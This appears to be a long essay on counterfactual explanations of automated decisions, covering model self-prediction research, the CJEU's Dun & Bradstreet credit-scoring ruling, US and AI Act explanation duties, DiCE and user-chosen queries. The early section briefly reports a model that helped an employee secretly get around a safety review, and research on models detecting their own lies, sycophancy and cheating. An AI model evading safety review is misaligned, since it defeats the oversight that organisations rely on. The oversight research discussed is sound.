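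In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change their behavior, using thousands of real edits whose effects they had already measured. The models improved on new cases, including conversations from a different source. Training them to explain their behavior in their own words gave weaker and mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models learned to introspect, since a model can also improve by learning general patterns in its own behavior. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reported that a version of Qwen3.6-27B, trained partly on such edits, detected its own sycophancy, lies and cheating better than larger outside models trained on the same data.

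These results suggest that self-prediction is at least partly a skill models can learn. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that checking a particular edit doesn't require the model's prediction, because one can make the edit and run the model.

### What an overseer can check

Karvonen and colleagues show how to make that check when the model's output varies. They run the original text and the edited text 30 times each and compare how often the behavior occurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. The code's parameters were named "max" and "min" but did not work as a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 answers. Repetition matters because an edit that changes the decision only half the time has an even chance of looking valid in a single run.

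An overseer can also check whether a counterfactual changes more than it needs to. Kalyvas and colleagues illustrate their method with a review calling a film dull, predictable and unable to engage the audience. The model's counterfactual calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The model classifies the new text as positive, but the edit replaced all three criticisms when one or two replacements might have been enough. There are only six ways to make some but not all of the replacements, so the overseer can run the model on each. For the mansion, the overseer could restore the original number of bathrooms and see whether the predicted price stays above \$1.5 million.

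Such tests can show that part of a change was unnecessary, but they can't establish that no smaller change exists. If any of 10,000 words could replace each word in a 100-word review, there are about a million ways to change one word and about 500 billion ways to change two. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore claim only that the edited texts stayed close to the originals, not that their models found the smallest possible edits. Mayne and colleagues could make the stronger claim in 2025 because they had a complete list of cases.

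Finding out whether the model left out a more telling counterfactual is harder still, because the overseer has to think of it first. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", which few people would have thought to test. When the researchers changed it to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

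Karvonen and colleagues automate part of this work by having a second model propose edits and run five to 15 experiments on each surprising behavior, at a cost of \$1 to \$2. This finds many causes that a person would miss. But many of the resulting explanations are probably partly wrong or leave out something important, so the researchers rely only on the measured effect of each edit.

An overseer can test directly for dependence on sex or race, as the researchers did by swapping the men and women in front of the car, but she may not be able to edit everything the model reads. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the researchers traced this to a line in the model's standing instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Companies write such instructions and often keep them secret, so an overseer who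 can change only the user's message could not edit that line to test its effect.

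## The European ruling on credit scoring and the choice it leaves to companies

A company that keeps its method secret may still have to explain its decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, considered how much a credit scoring company must explain. One sentence of the judgment describes something very similar to a counterfactual explanation.

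### A refusal over ten euros a month

A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, went to court and argued that trade secrecy protected everything else.

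In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not let CK understand how the company had arrived at her score. The decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, considered that the company had done enough. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

That court suspected that the company's account was false. The information CK had received showed that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. An expert appointed by the court listed the minimum she should receive:

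- the personal data the company had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert said that, to let her check all this, the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

Anyone with the first four items could work out the counterfactuals herself. If incomes between 25,000 and 30,000 euros all earned 10 points and the next range earned 14, she would know at what income a raise would start to help, and she could add up the effect of any combination of changes.

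The Vienna court sent the CJEU six questions. It asked how much a company must disclose, and whether the person must be able to contest the decision and check that the explanation is true. It also asked what should happen when checking would expose trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could exempt trade secrets as a rule.

### What the court required

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The CJEU noted that the sense of "meaningful" varies across the regulation's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasize usefulness, the Romanian version emphasizes relevance, and the Spanish and Polish versions emphasize importance. The English and German words can also mean that the information is easy to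 understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary.

The court held that a person can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let the person understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. According to the court, the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

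The CJEU then turned to counterfactuals. It wrote that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could decide that an explanation is clear enough if it tells her how far changes in her data would have altered the outcome. This is an option for the national court, and the CJEU introduced it with "inter alia", so other kinds of explanation may also be enough. The sentence appears in the CJEU's reasoning but not in the formal answers at the end. In *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, SCL, a society for technology lawyers, writes cautiously that such information "could be appropriate".

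The court was firmer about the contradiction in CK's case. It required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the actual assessment and the result it had given her.

A company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not apply its general rule denying access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret, because EU law requires this balancing in each case.

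The procedure could give an authority or a court the access an auditor needs. With the formula and CK's data, the authority or court could recalculate her score and test other inputs. However, the judgment does not require it to ask which other counterfactuals the company had found.

### Three notices for one refusal

Suppose the bank in the first section is in the EU and its model decides without human involvement, so Article 15(1)(h) applies. The bank could tell the applicant that an income of 42 would have been enough, or a debt of 4, or five years in the job. All three explanations are true and easy to understand, and from any of them the applicant can learn how far a variation in their data would have changed the result.

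The ruling does restrict the bank in some ways. The bank should list income, debt and years in the job, because it used all three, and not mention only income. In the case from Hinns and colleagues, the lender reported e3 to avoid mentioning gender. Under the ruling, the lender would have to tell the woman that gender was among the data it used. She would then have a reason to ask about it, although she still wouldn't know whether it had affected her result.

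The applicant whose debt the bank had overstated could also find the error by asking for their file. The CJEU pointed out that Article 15 separately entitles people to see the data held about them, so that they can check it. The file would show a debt of 10 whichever notice the bank had sent. Huang and Grote recommend something close to this for errors of this kind.

The judgment otherwise leaves the choice of counterfactual open. It does not specify which feature the bank should vary or how many alternatives it should give. It also does not require a change that the person could make, or the smallest change, which would need a distance measure to compare changes. The bank writes the notice, so it makes these choices first, and a court may never see the notice unless someone challenges it.

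The ruling does not make clear which result has to change. The CJEU gives a credit profile as an example of a result, and in CK's case one company produced the assessment while another refused the contract. Read literally, the sentence would allow the bank to say, truthfully, that an income of 40 would have raised the applicant's score from 9 to 14, even though the model would still have refused the loan. A court would probably reject such a notice from a bank that knows its own cutoff. A scoring company might have a better excuse, since it may not know each client's cutoff.

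A lawyer for the applicant could argue that the purpose of the right limits which counterfactuals a bank may choose. The CJEU's main concern was that people should be able to contest the decision. If the model penalizes women, a counterfactual about gender helps an applicant do that, while one about income does not. On this argument, a bank that deliberately picks the counterfactual least useful for a challenge has not provided meaningful information, even if its notice is true. This seems a better reading than one that accepts any true counterfactual. But the CJEU did not adopt this reading, and a bank could reply that it also has to be concise.

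### Principal reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific, principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for consumer credit rules, states in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

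This gives a lender less freedom than the European sentence about variations, because it can't name a minor factor just because changing that factor would have reversed the decision. The official commentary's comparison of points also needs no distance. But it allows two comparison groups, and they can give different answers. In this example the averages are invented:

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average for those who only just passed | Average for all applicants |
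|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 20 | 16 |
| Debt | −10 | −9 | −5 |
| Years in job | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Applicant's largest shortfall | | income, by 5 | debt, by 5 |

The applicant's main problem is income if the bank compares them with people who only just passed, and debt if it compares them with everyone who applied. The bank could defend either reason, but the applicant could not tell from either how much of a change would have been enough.

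The CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on this duty. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, it stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. On May 12, 2025, it withdrew 67 guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center, an American nonprofit, marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn. Its entry for the later *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* has no such note at the top, so that circular appears not to have been withdrawn.

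According to NCLC's summary of *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, the CFPB withdrew the documents mainly because its policy was no longer to issue guidance, and it did not dispute their content. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, reported in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, so the CFPB might still restore some of the documents.

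The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which the CFPB cannot change by withdrawing a circular. In criticizing the later circular, the law firm Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) pointed out that an appendix to Regulation B had stated for decades that a lender may not tick the closest reason on a sample form if that was not the factor it used. In late 2026, an American lender with a complex model therefore still has to give the real principal reasons, but it has less official guidance on how to do so.

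### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that a company or public body bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses.

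The right differs from the GDPR's in two ways that matter for credit. It does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision by a loan officer who relies on a score. It also puts the duty to explain on whoever uses the system, which in CK's case would be the phone company rather than Dun & Bradstreet, which owed her an explanation under the GDPR. A phone company that only buys scores may be unable to run the model on changed inputs, and would then need the scoring company's help to give her a counterfactual.

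It is harder to establish when the right applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk uses such as credit assessment from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date did not change, so Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026.

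A bank that refuses a loan today could still argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. For high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, the Act applies to operators only if the design later changes significantly. A scoring model introduced this year and left unchanged might therefore remain outside Article 86 even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

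An applicant could reply that legislators postponed specific sections but not Article 86, and that the article identifies the systems it covers through a list in an annex. This is a reasonable argument about the starting date, but it does not fully resolve the exception for older systems. For now, someone refused by a fully automated system has a stronger case under the GDPR than under Article 86.

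Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. According to a legal commentary published by AlgoSoc, the article may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems.

The article gives companies little help in choosing an explanation. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for the Austrian consumer ministry, observe that the article does not specify in detail what information companies must provide. When they wrote in February 2025, no court had interpreted it, and one request for the CJEU to do so, *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), was pending. The phrase "main elements" seems closer to the American principal reasons than to a counterfactual. A bank might satisfy the requirement by naming income and debt, without telling the applicant what level of either would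 have led to approval.

### Who has taken up the choice

No later court decision or regulator's guidance seems to address which of several true counterfactuals a company should report. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on the AI Act, but they deal with which systems count as high-risk. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) reported in August that the final version was due by the end of the year. The European Parliament was then considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR. Commentary on the CJEU ruling has often focused on other questions. For example, A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* focuses on the conflict between access and trade secrets.

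The legal scholar Katja de Vries raised the problem in *"What if…?"-explanations*, several years before the ruling. The paper imagines an online marketplace that bans a seller for suspected fraud. The marketplace could give any of several explanations: the seller would have avoided the ban by working 40 percent less at night, by having a bank account in the EU, or by having one more star in the average review. De Vries also asks whether leaving gender or ethnicity out of the explanation would cover up discrimination. She accepts that choosing an explanation requires value judgments, but objects to presenting the result as neutral.

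The CJEU's ruling may not help a recipient find out how a company chose which counterfactual to give. The right covers the procedure by which the company used someone's data to reach a result. A company could argue that it chooses a counterfactual after that procedure is over, so the right doesn't cover the choice. Even an accurate answer to CK's request might then leave out the rule the company used to choose which variation to tell her about.

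A data protection authority is in a better position because the GDPR allows it to obtain all the information it needs for its tasks. It could ask a bank for the counterfactuals the bank found and the rule used to rank them. But without a sector standard like the one Hinns and colleagues propose, the authority would still have to decide for itself whether that rule was acceptable.

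## Proposals to show several counterfactuals or let people ask their own

A company can report several counterfactuals instead of picking one, which Wachter and colleagues often preferred. The best-known method for this is DiCE ("diverse counterfactual explanations"), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) presented in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. They designed it to offer people different routes to a better decision, since a particular person may be unable to make a given change. Reporting the nearest few counterfactuals would not do this, because they might be nearly identical, such as incomes of 42, 42.1 and 42.2 for the loan applicant in the first section.

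### How DiCE scores a set

DiCE measures the similarity of two counterfactuals as 1/(1 + distance). It puts the similarities between all the counterfactuals in a set into a square grid and calculates the grid's determinant, a number that is zero if two rows are identical. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the rows are (1, s) and (s, 1), and the determinant is 1 − s².

| Distance between the two | Similarity | Diversity score |
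|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

Two identical counterfactuals get a diversity score of zero. The score rises quickly as they begin to differ, then more slowly, so the search gains little by making them extremely different.

The method searches for the set of counterfactuals that minimizes a penalty for missing the desired decision, plus 0.5 times the average distance from the actual case, minus the diversity score. Mothilal and colleagues chose the weights, 0.5 for distance and 1 for diversity, after trying several values.

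Suppose the bank wants to show the loan applicant two of the three single-feature counterfactuals. It divides the changes by the median absolute deviations used earlier (15, 8 and 2) and averages them over the features, as DiCE does. All three counterfactuals score exactly 15, so the table omits the penalty, which is the same for each. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

| Pair | Average distance from the applicant | Diversity score | Total, diversity weight 0.5 | Total, weight 0.6 | Total, weight 1 |
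|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 42, debt of 4 | 0.258 | 0.565 | **−0.153** | −0.210 | −0.436 |
| Debt of 4, 5 years in the job | 0.375 | 0.673 | −0.149 | **−0.217** | −0.486 |
| Income of 42, 5 years in the job | 0.383 | 0.680 | −0.148 | −0.216 | **−0.488** |

Each pair scores best under one of the three weights. With the weight that Mothilal and colleagues chose, the bank would leave out debt, the one feature that would help the applicant notice if the bank's file overstated their debt. The totals are close, and a real search could also pick counterfactuals that combine changes. But the bank could truthfully describe any of the three pairs as a diverse set of nearby counterfactuals.

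The bank also decides how many counterfactuals to show. If it showed three instead of two, the applicant would hear about debt whichever of these weights it used. Mothilal and colleagues thought using different weights for different people would be problematic, so they used one pair of weights for everyone. A bank that did the same couldn't adjust the weights for a particular applicant.

The choice of which features may change probably matters most. In one example, the model predicted that a Black woman over 45 with ten earlier offenses and a felony charge would reoffend. DiCE returned four counterfactuals, and one of them changed only her race, to white. Mothilal and colleagues note that she can't act on this but that it raises questions about racial bias in the model. They also expect an expert or the user to list the features nobody can change, so that DiCE can hold them fixed. If the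 list included race, she would not see that counterfactual.

### What diversity adds

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four data sets. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten at a time. Searches without the diversity term increasingly returned duplicates or invalid results as more counterfactuals were requested. But DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the actual case.

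DiCE's developers tested its sets of counterfactuals with a simulated reader rather than with people. The reader was a simple program that saw the actual case and a few counterfactuals, then predicted the model's decision on each new case by copying the decision for the nearest example. On the Adult income data, with four counterfactuals and new cases close to the original, the program scored 0.44 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. LIME's linear approximation of the model scored 0.19. But sets from searches without DiCE's diversity term usually did about as well as DiCE's, so most of the benefit seems to have come from simply having several counterfactuals.

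Showing more counterfactuals can also mean showing more bad ones. On the same data, over a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were impossible. Most gave someone a higher degree without making them older, and others took a degree away. Mothilal and colleagues removed these with a filter based on known causal relations that the user has to supply.

### Listing routes one by one

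Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, had already proposed another way to get a varied list from a linear model. A solver finds the nearest counterfactual, then searches again with that counterfactual's change forbidden. For the loan applicant, under the same scaling, the first counterfactual would be a debt of 4. With changes to debt forbidden, the next would be an income of 42, and the one after that would be five years in the job. The method allows a change again if forbidding it would leave no valid counterfactual, and stops when a counterfactual repeats.

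Russell tried this on the five law students from Wachter and colleagues' example, using a simpler model trained on the same kind of data. In the original example, the white student with an exam score of 48 learned only that a lower score would have made the prediction average. Russell's list for this student includes a second counterfactual, in which being recorded as Black would have been enough to bring the prediction below average. The list therefore shows the student a racial bias that the nearest counterfactual left out.

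For another white student, though, race comes third, after exam score and grade average. A provider that showed only the first two would hide the bias again. Russell recommends shortening lists before giving them to consumers because the later entries become unwieldy. In one example from credit data, the last entry requires 13 changes at once. But there is no obvious cutoff, and a provider could choose one after seeing which entries it would remove.

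A list of end points also leaves out how the routes to them relate. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (Sokol, Small and Xuan, 2025) calls the set of all these routes the "explanatory multiverse" and proposes comparing routes by how many other options remain open along the way. For example, someone who needs a loan could take a full-time job or go back to university, but either choice may rule out the other.

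The loan applicant could start by paying off 3,000 euros of debt, which would earn three of the six missing points. The other three could come from 6,000 euros more income, another 3,000 euros off the debt, or a year and a half more in the job. An applicant who starts by changing jobs for a higher salary loses the points for years in the old job. Telling people which first steps keep the most routes open seems useful and could be easier to take in than a long list. Sokol and colleagues themselves warn that a large number of counterfactuals is likely to overwhelm people unless something filters them.

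### What people conclude

Experiments with people are less encouraging than the results from the simulated reader. One question is whether people understand what a counterfactual is about. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read a counterfactual for each of nine features, such as that the system would have predicted a salary of £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant.

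The third group was more willing to recommend changes such as buying the plant, but it did not rate the features as better predictors of salary than the second group did. People in the third group seem to have taken statements about the model as statements about what raises salaries. The effect was small (η² = 0.03, meaning that group membership explained about 3 percent of the variation in answers). It was absent for education and for working in the public or private sector, which people already believed affect pay.

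Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave half of them a note explaining that the AI had learned correlations, which need not be causes. Among those who read counterfactuals, the note lowered the recommendations to about the level of the group that saw only the prediction. A bank could add such a note at almost no cost. Each person in the counterfactual group read nine counterfactuals, so giving people several is evidently not enough to stop them from mistaking correlations for causes.

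People may also overestimate how much counterfactuals help them. In four experiments with 731 participants, *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, such as "because you asked for a high amount, your loan application was not approved". Participants judged the counterfactuals more helpful but predicted the AI's decisions no more accurately with them.

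There is less evidence comparing one counterfactual with several. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, April 2026) cites an earlier loan experiment in which people who explored several counterfactuals understood the model better, and were more satisfied, than people who saw one. A provider can also put more information into each explanation. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) found that counterfactuals giving a single point were not significantly better than no explanation, while those giving a range of values improved understanding and trust. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) reported "modest but definite" gains in understanding from counterfactuals that each cover a group of similar cases. For the loan applicant, "any income of 42 or more, if nothing else changes" might therefore teach more than "an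 income of 42".

Kölmel and colleagues ran their own experiment to test whether people benefit from controlling the search. They gave 64 students in technical subjects half an hour to work out how a model used five features, labeled only A to E. Everyone could generate sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked, using a modified version of DiCE. One group had fixed settings and another had random ones. The third could adjust how readily the search changed each feature, or exclude a feature.

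| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own settings | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, tested, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 | not significant |
| Understanding, self-rated, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 | 0.10 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 | 0.33 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 | 0.26 |

The students who controlled the settings learned no more than the others, and found the task considerably harder and more frustrating. With about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in understanding. The task was also simple enough that all three groups did well, which left little room for control to help. And adjusting a search's settings is different from asking a question one cares about, such as "Would you have approved me if I were a man?" Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will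 understand a decision better just because they can explore it themselves.

People differ in which counterfactuals they want, which is a reason to give them some choice. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* reports a two-day study of 41 people in realistic credit scenarios. A model of how each person weighed the changes predicted their preferred counterfactual 84 percent of the time. In an earlier pilot, ordinary distance did so 64 percent of the time. These figures concern advice people would like to follow, which may not help them challenge a decision.

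### The main reason or any forbidden one

The philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call it "explanation hacking" when a decision maker picks the counterfactuals that serve its own interests. Their 2025 proposal, as Huang and Grote describe it, is to give people the explanation that best helps them understand why the model made the decision. That would stop a bank from naming a minor feature, much as the American rule on principal reasons does.

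Huang and Grote reply that this is too limited for someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose the bank's model uses the original loan formula but takes one point off every woman's score. A woman with an income of 30, a debt of 6 and three years in the job gets 15 − 6 + 6 − 1 = 14, and the model refuses her, though it would have approved a man with the same record. Her debt lowers her score by six points and her sex by only one, so an accurate account of the main reasons might well mention debt and leave out sex.

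Huang and Grote hold that she may rely on that fact even though sex was not the main reason, just as Kenji could rely on the counterfactual about race even though it was not the smallest change. They set two conditions. The feature must be inadmissible, meaning that the law or the institution's own rules forbid the decision to depend on it, and the dependence must be "robust enough to trigger review". The evidence needs only to show a serious possibility of error, and the review then decides whether to overturn the decision.

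This seems right, and it doesn't conflict with giving people the main reason as well.

However, if "robust" meant that the counterfactual must hold for other, equally accurate models, this requirement could hide discrimination in the same way as a search for robust counterfactuals. It would be better to ask whether the dependence remains after small changes to her own record, so that a complaint doesn't rest on a quirk at one exact point.

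### Too many combinations to check

Huang and Grote propose letting the person affected test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, rather than trying to specify the right explanation in advance. The company then can't decide which ones to test. Kyle Behm, whose job applications failed after personality tests, could have asked whether a better test result would have got him the job. A hiring company could not have answered with the true but useless fact that a PhD would have.

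People who ask their own questions may need to test combinations of features as well as each feature alone. Huang and Grote give the example of an applicant whom a model would not have interviewed if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have interviewed if she had been a white man. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. With k inadmissible yes-or-no features, there are 2ᵏ combinations of values, one of which is the person's actual record. That leaves 2ᵏ − 1 to check: 3 for two features, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten. Features with more than two values add further combinations. For example, five recorded categories for race, two for sex and ten age bands leave 5 × 2 × 10 − 1 = 99 to check.

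Some models can be checked with far fewer queries. The loan model adds up points, so an applicant could set every inadmissible feature to the value that earns the most points and query the model once. If the model still rejects the application, no smaller combination of those changes would have worked. But the applicant would have to know which values earn the most points, and the shortcut fails for models in which features interact. Under the "exclusive or" rule from the section on cherry-picking, changing one feature can reverse a decision while changing both leaves it unchanged.

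A computer can run 1,023 variations of one loan application almost instantly, so the number matters mainly because Huang and Grote's proposal would have to limit how many queries an applicant can make. The bank could instead run all the combinations itself and report any that changed the decision. The applicant would then learn what she needs for a complaint and could save her queries for suspicions that only she has.

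An applicant would have to trust the bank's answers, though, even if she chose the questions herself. She could discover that an answer about income was false by changing her income as it suggested and reapplying, but she can't reapply as a man to check what the bank told her about sex. To check answers about traits she can't change, an auditor would need to run the model, or the bank would need to prove that its answers came from a model it had committed to beforehand.

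Even true answers can miss discrimination. Huang and Grote note that a model may use a feature such as postcode as a substitute for race. Changing the recorded race would then have no effect, and many models don't take race as an input. The applicant could ask about her postcode instead, but she would need further evidence to show that the model was using it as a substitute for race.

### What queries give away

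Huang and Grote acknowledge that outsiders could use queries to reconstruct a model or infer private information. Suppose the loan applicant knows that the model adds up income, debt and years in the job, and asks only whether it would approve a given record. She could recover the bank's rule almost exactly with 13 questions. To find the lowest sufficient income between 31 and 62, she can ask about the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. After five questions, one value is left. The same method finds the debt and the number of years that would be enough in at most four questions each, if she searches debts from 0 to 9 and years from 3 to 18.

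A limit of five questions per person would stop her from doing this alone, but three refused applicants with identical finances could share the answers they received. Doing the same with a larger model takes many more queries, which a larger group can supply.

Huang and Grote point to methods that protect private information in counterfactual explanations. These methods work only if the number of queries is limited, but a limit also makes people less likely to find the evidence they need. Huang and Grote suggest setting the limit according to what is at stake, but don't give a number. A person who has lost a mortgage or a job could reasonably expect to ask more questions than someone refused a cheap phone contract.

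It would also make sense for a bank to limit how many questions people can ask about income, since repeated questions reveal its cutoffs. It could answer questions about whether sex or race mattered without a limit, because the answers reveal little that it has a legitimate reason to keep secret.

### Knowing what to ask

A person who can make many queries may still not think of the right one. Huang and Grote compare this to visiting a doctor about unexplained headaches. Patients know their own habits better than anyone but may not realize which habits matter. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have realized it was relevant to the personality test.

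Recognizing the answer can be just as hard. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man named Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not if he weren't vegan. This makes sense in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. Even if the model is right 95 percent of the time, he has good reason to think it is wrong about him. To see this, he has to know about iron in vegan diets, anemia and his own condition, and connect them to the model's answer.

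Huang and Grote propose two kinds of help. Companies could publish model cards, which are short documents about how a model performs, and include the features that matter most on average. This would suggest what to ask about first, though an average can hide a feature that matters only for a small group. People could also get a case worker, someone with legal, statistical and subject knowledge who helps them choose questions and interpret the answers. A case worker who had seen earlier complaints about a personality test could have told Behm to ask about it. This help also fits what Kölmel and colleagues found, since the students with the most control over the search reported the most strain and had little guidance on how to use that control.

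Huang and Grote concede that their proposal removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals as a cheap explanation, because case workers cost money. The proposal could also help people game the model, which tends to benefit those who are already privileged, and it may conflict with trade secrets. They leave open how much of this is acceptable, and caution against treating counterfactual explanations alone as a low-cost solution.

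Their proposal is most convincing as an addition to checks that don't depend on the applicant. For each refusal, a company could automatically test every combination of inadmissible features under an auditor's supervision. It could also show people the records it holds about them. People could then use their own questions to test what no standard test would cover, such as whether a hospital's model would still classify Yaojun as high-risk if his record included thalassemia.
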